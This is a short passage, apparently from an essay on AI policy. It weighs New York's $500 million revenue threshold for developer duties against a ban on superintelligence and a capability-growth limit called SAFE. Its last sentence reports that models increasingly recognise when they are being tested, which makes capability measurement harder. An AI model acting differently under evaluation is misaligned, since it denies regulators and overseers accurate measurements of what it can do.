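The difficulty does not justify having no law. New York avoids much of it by applying its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is easy to check and at present covers the companies most likely to build a dangerous system. A ban on superintelligence can't rely on a revenue threshold, because it must define what nobody may build. SAFE limits how fast capabilities grow, so it doesn't have to define superintelligence. But it requires officials to measure capabilities reliably, in models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested.
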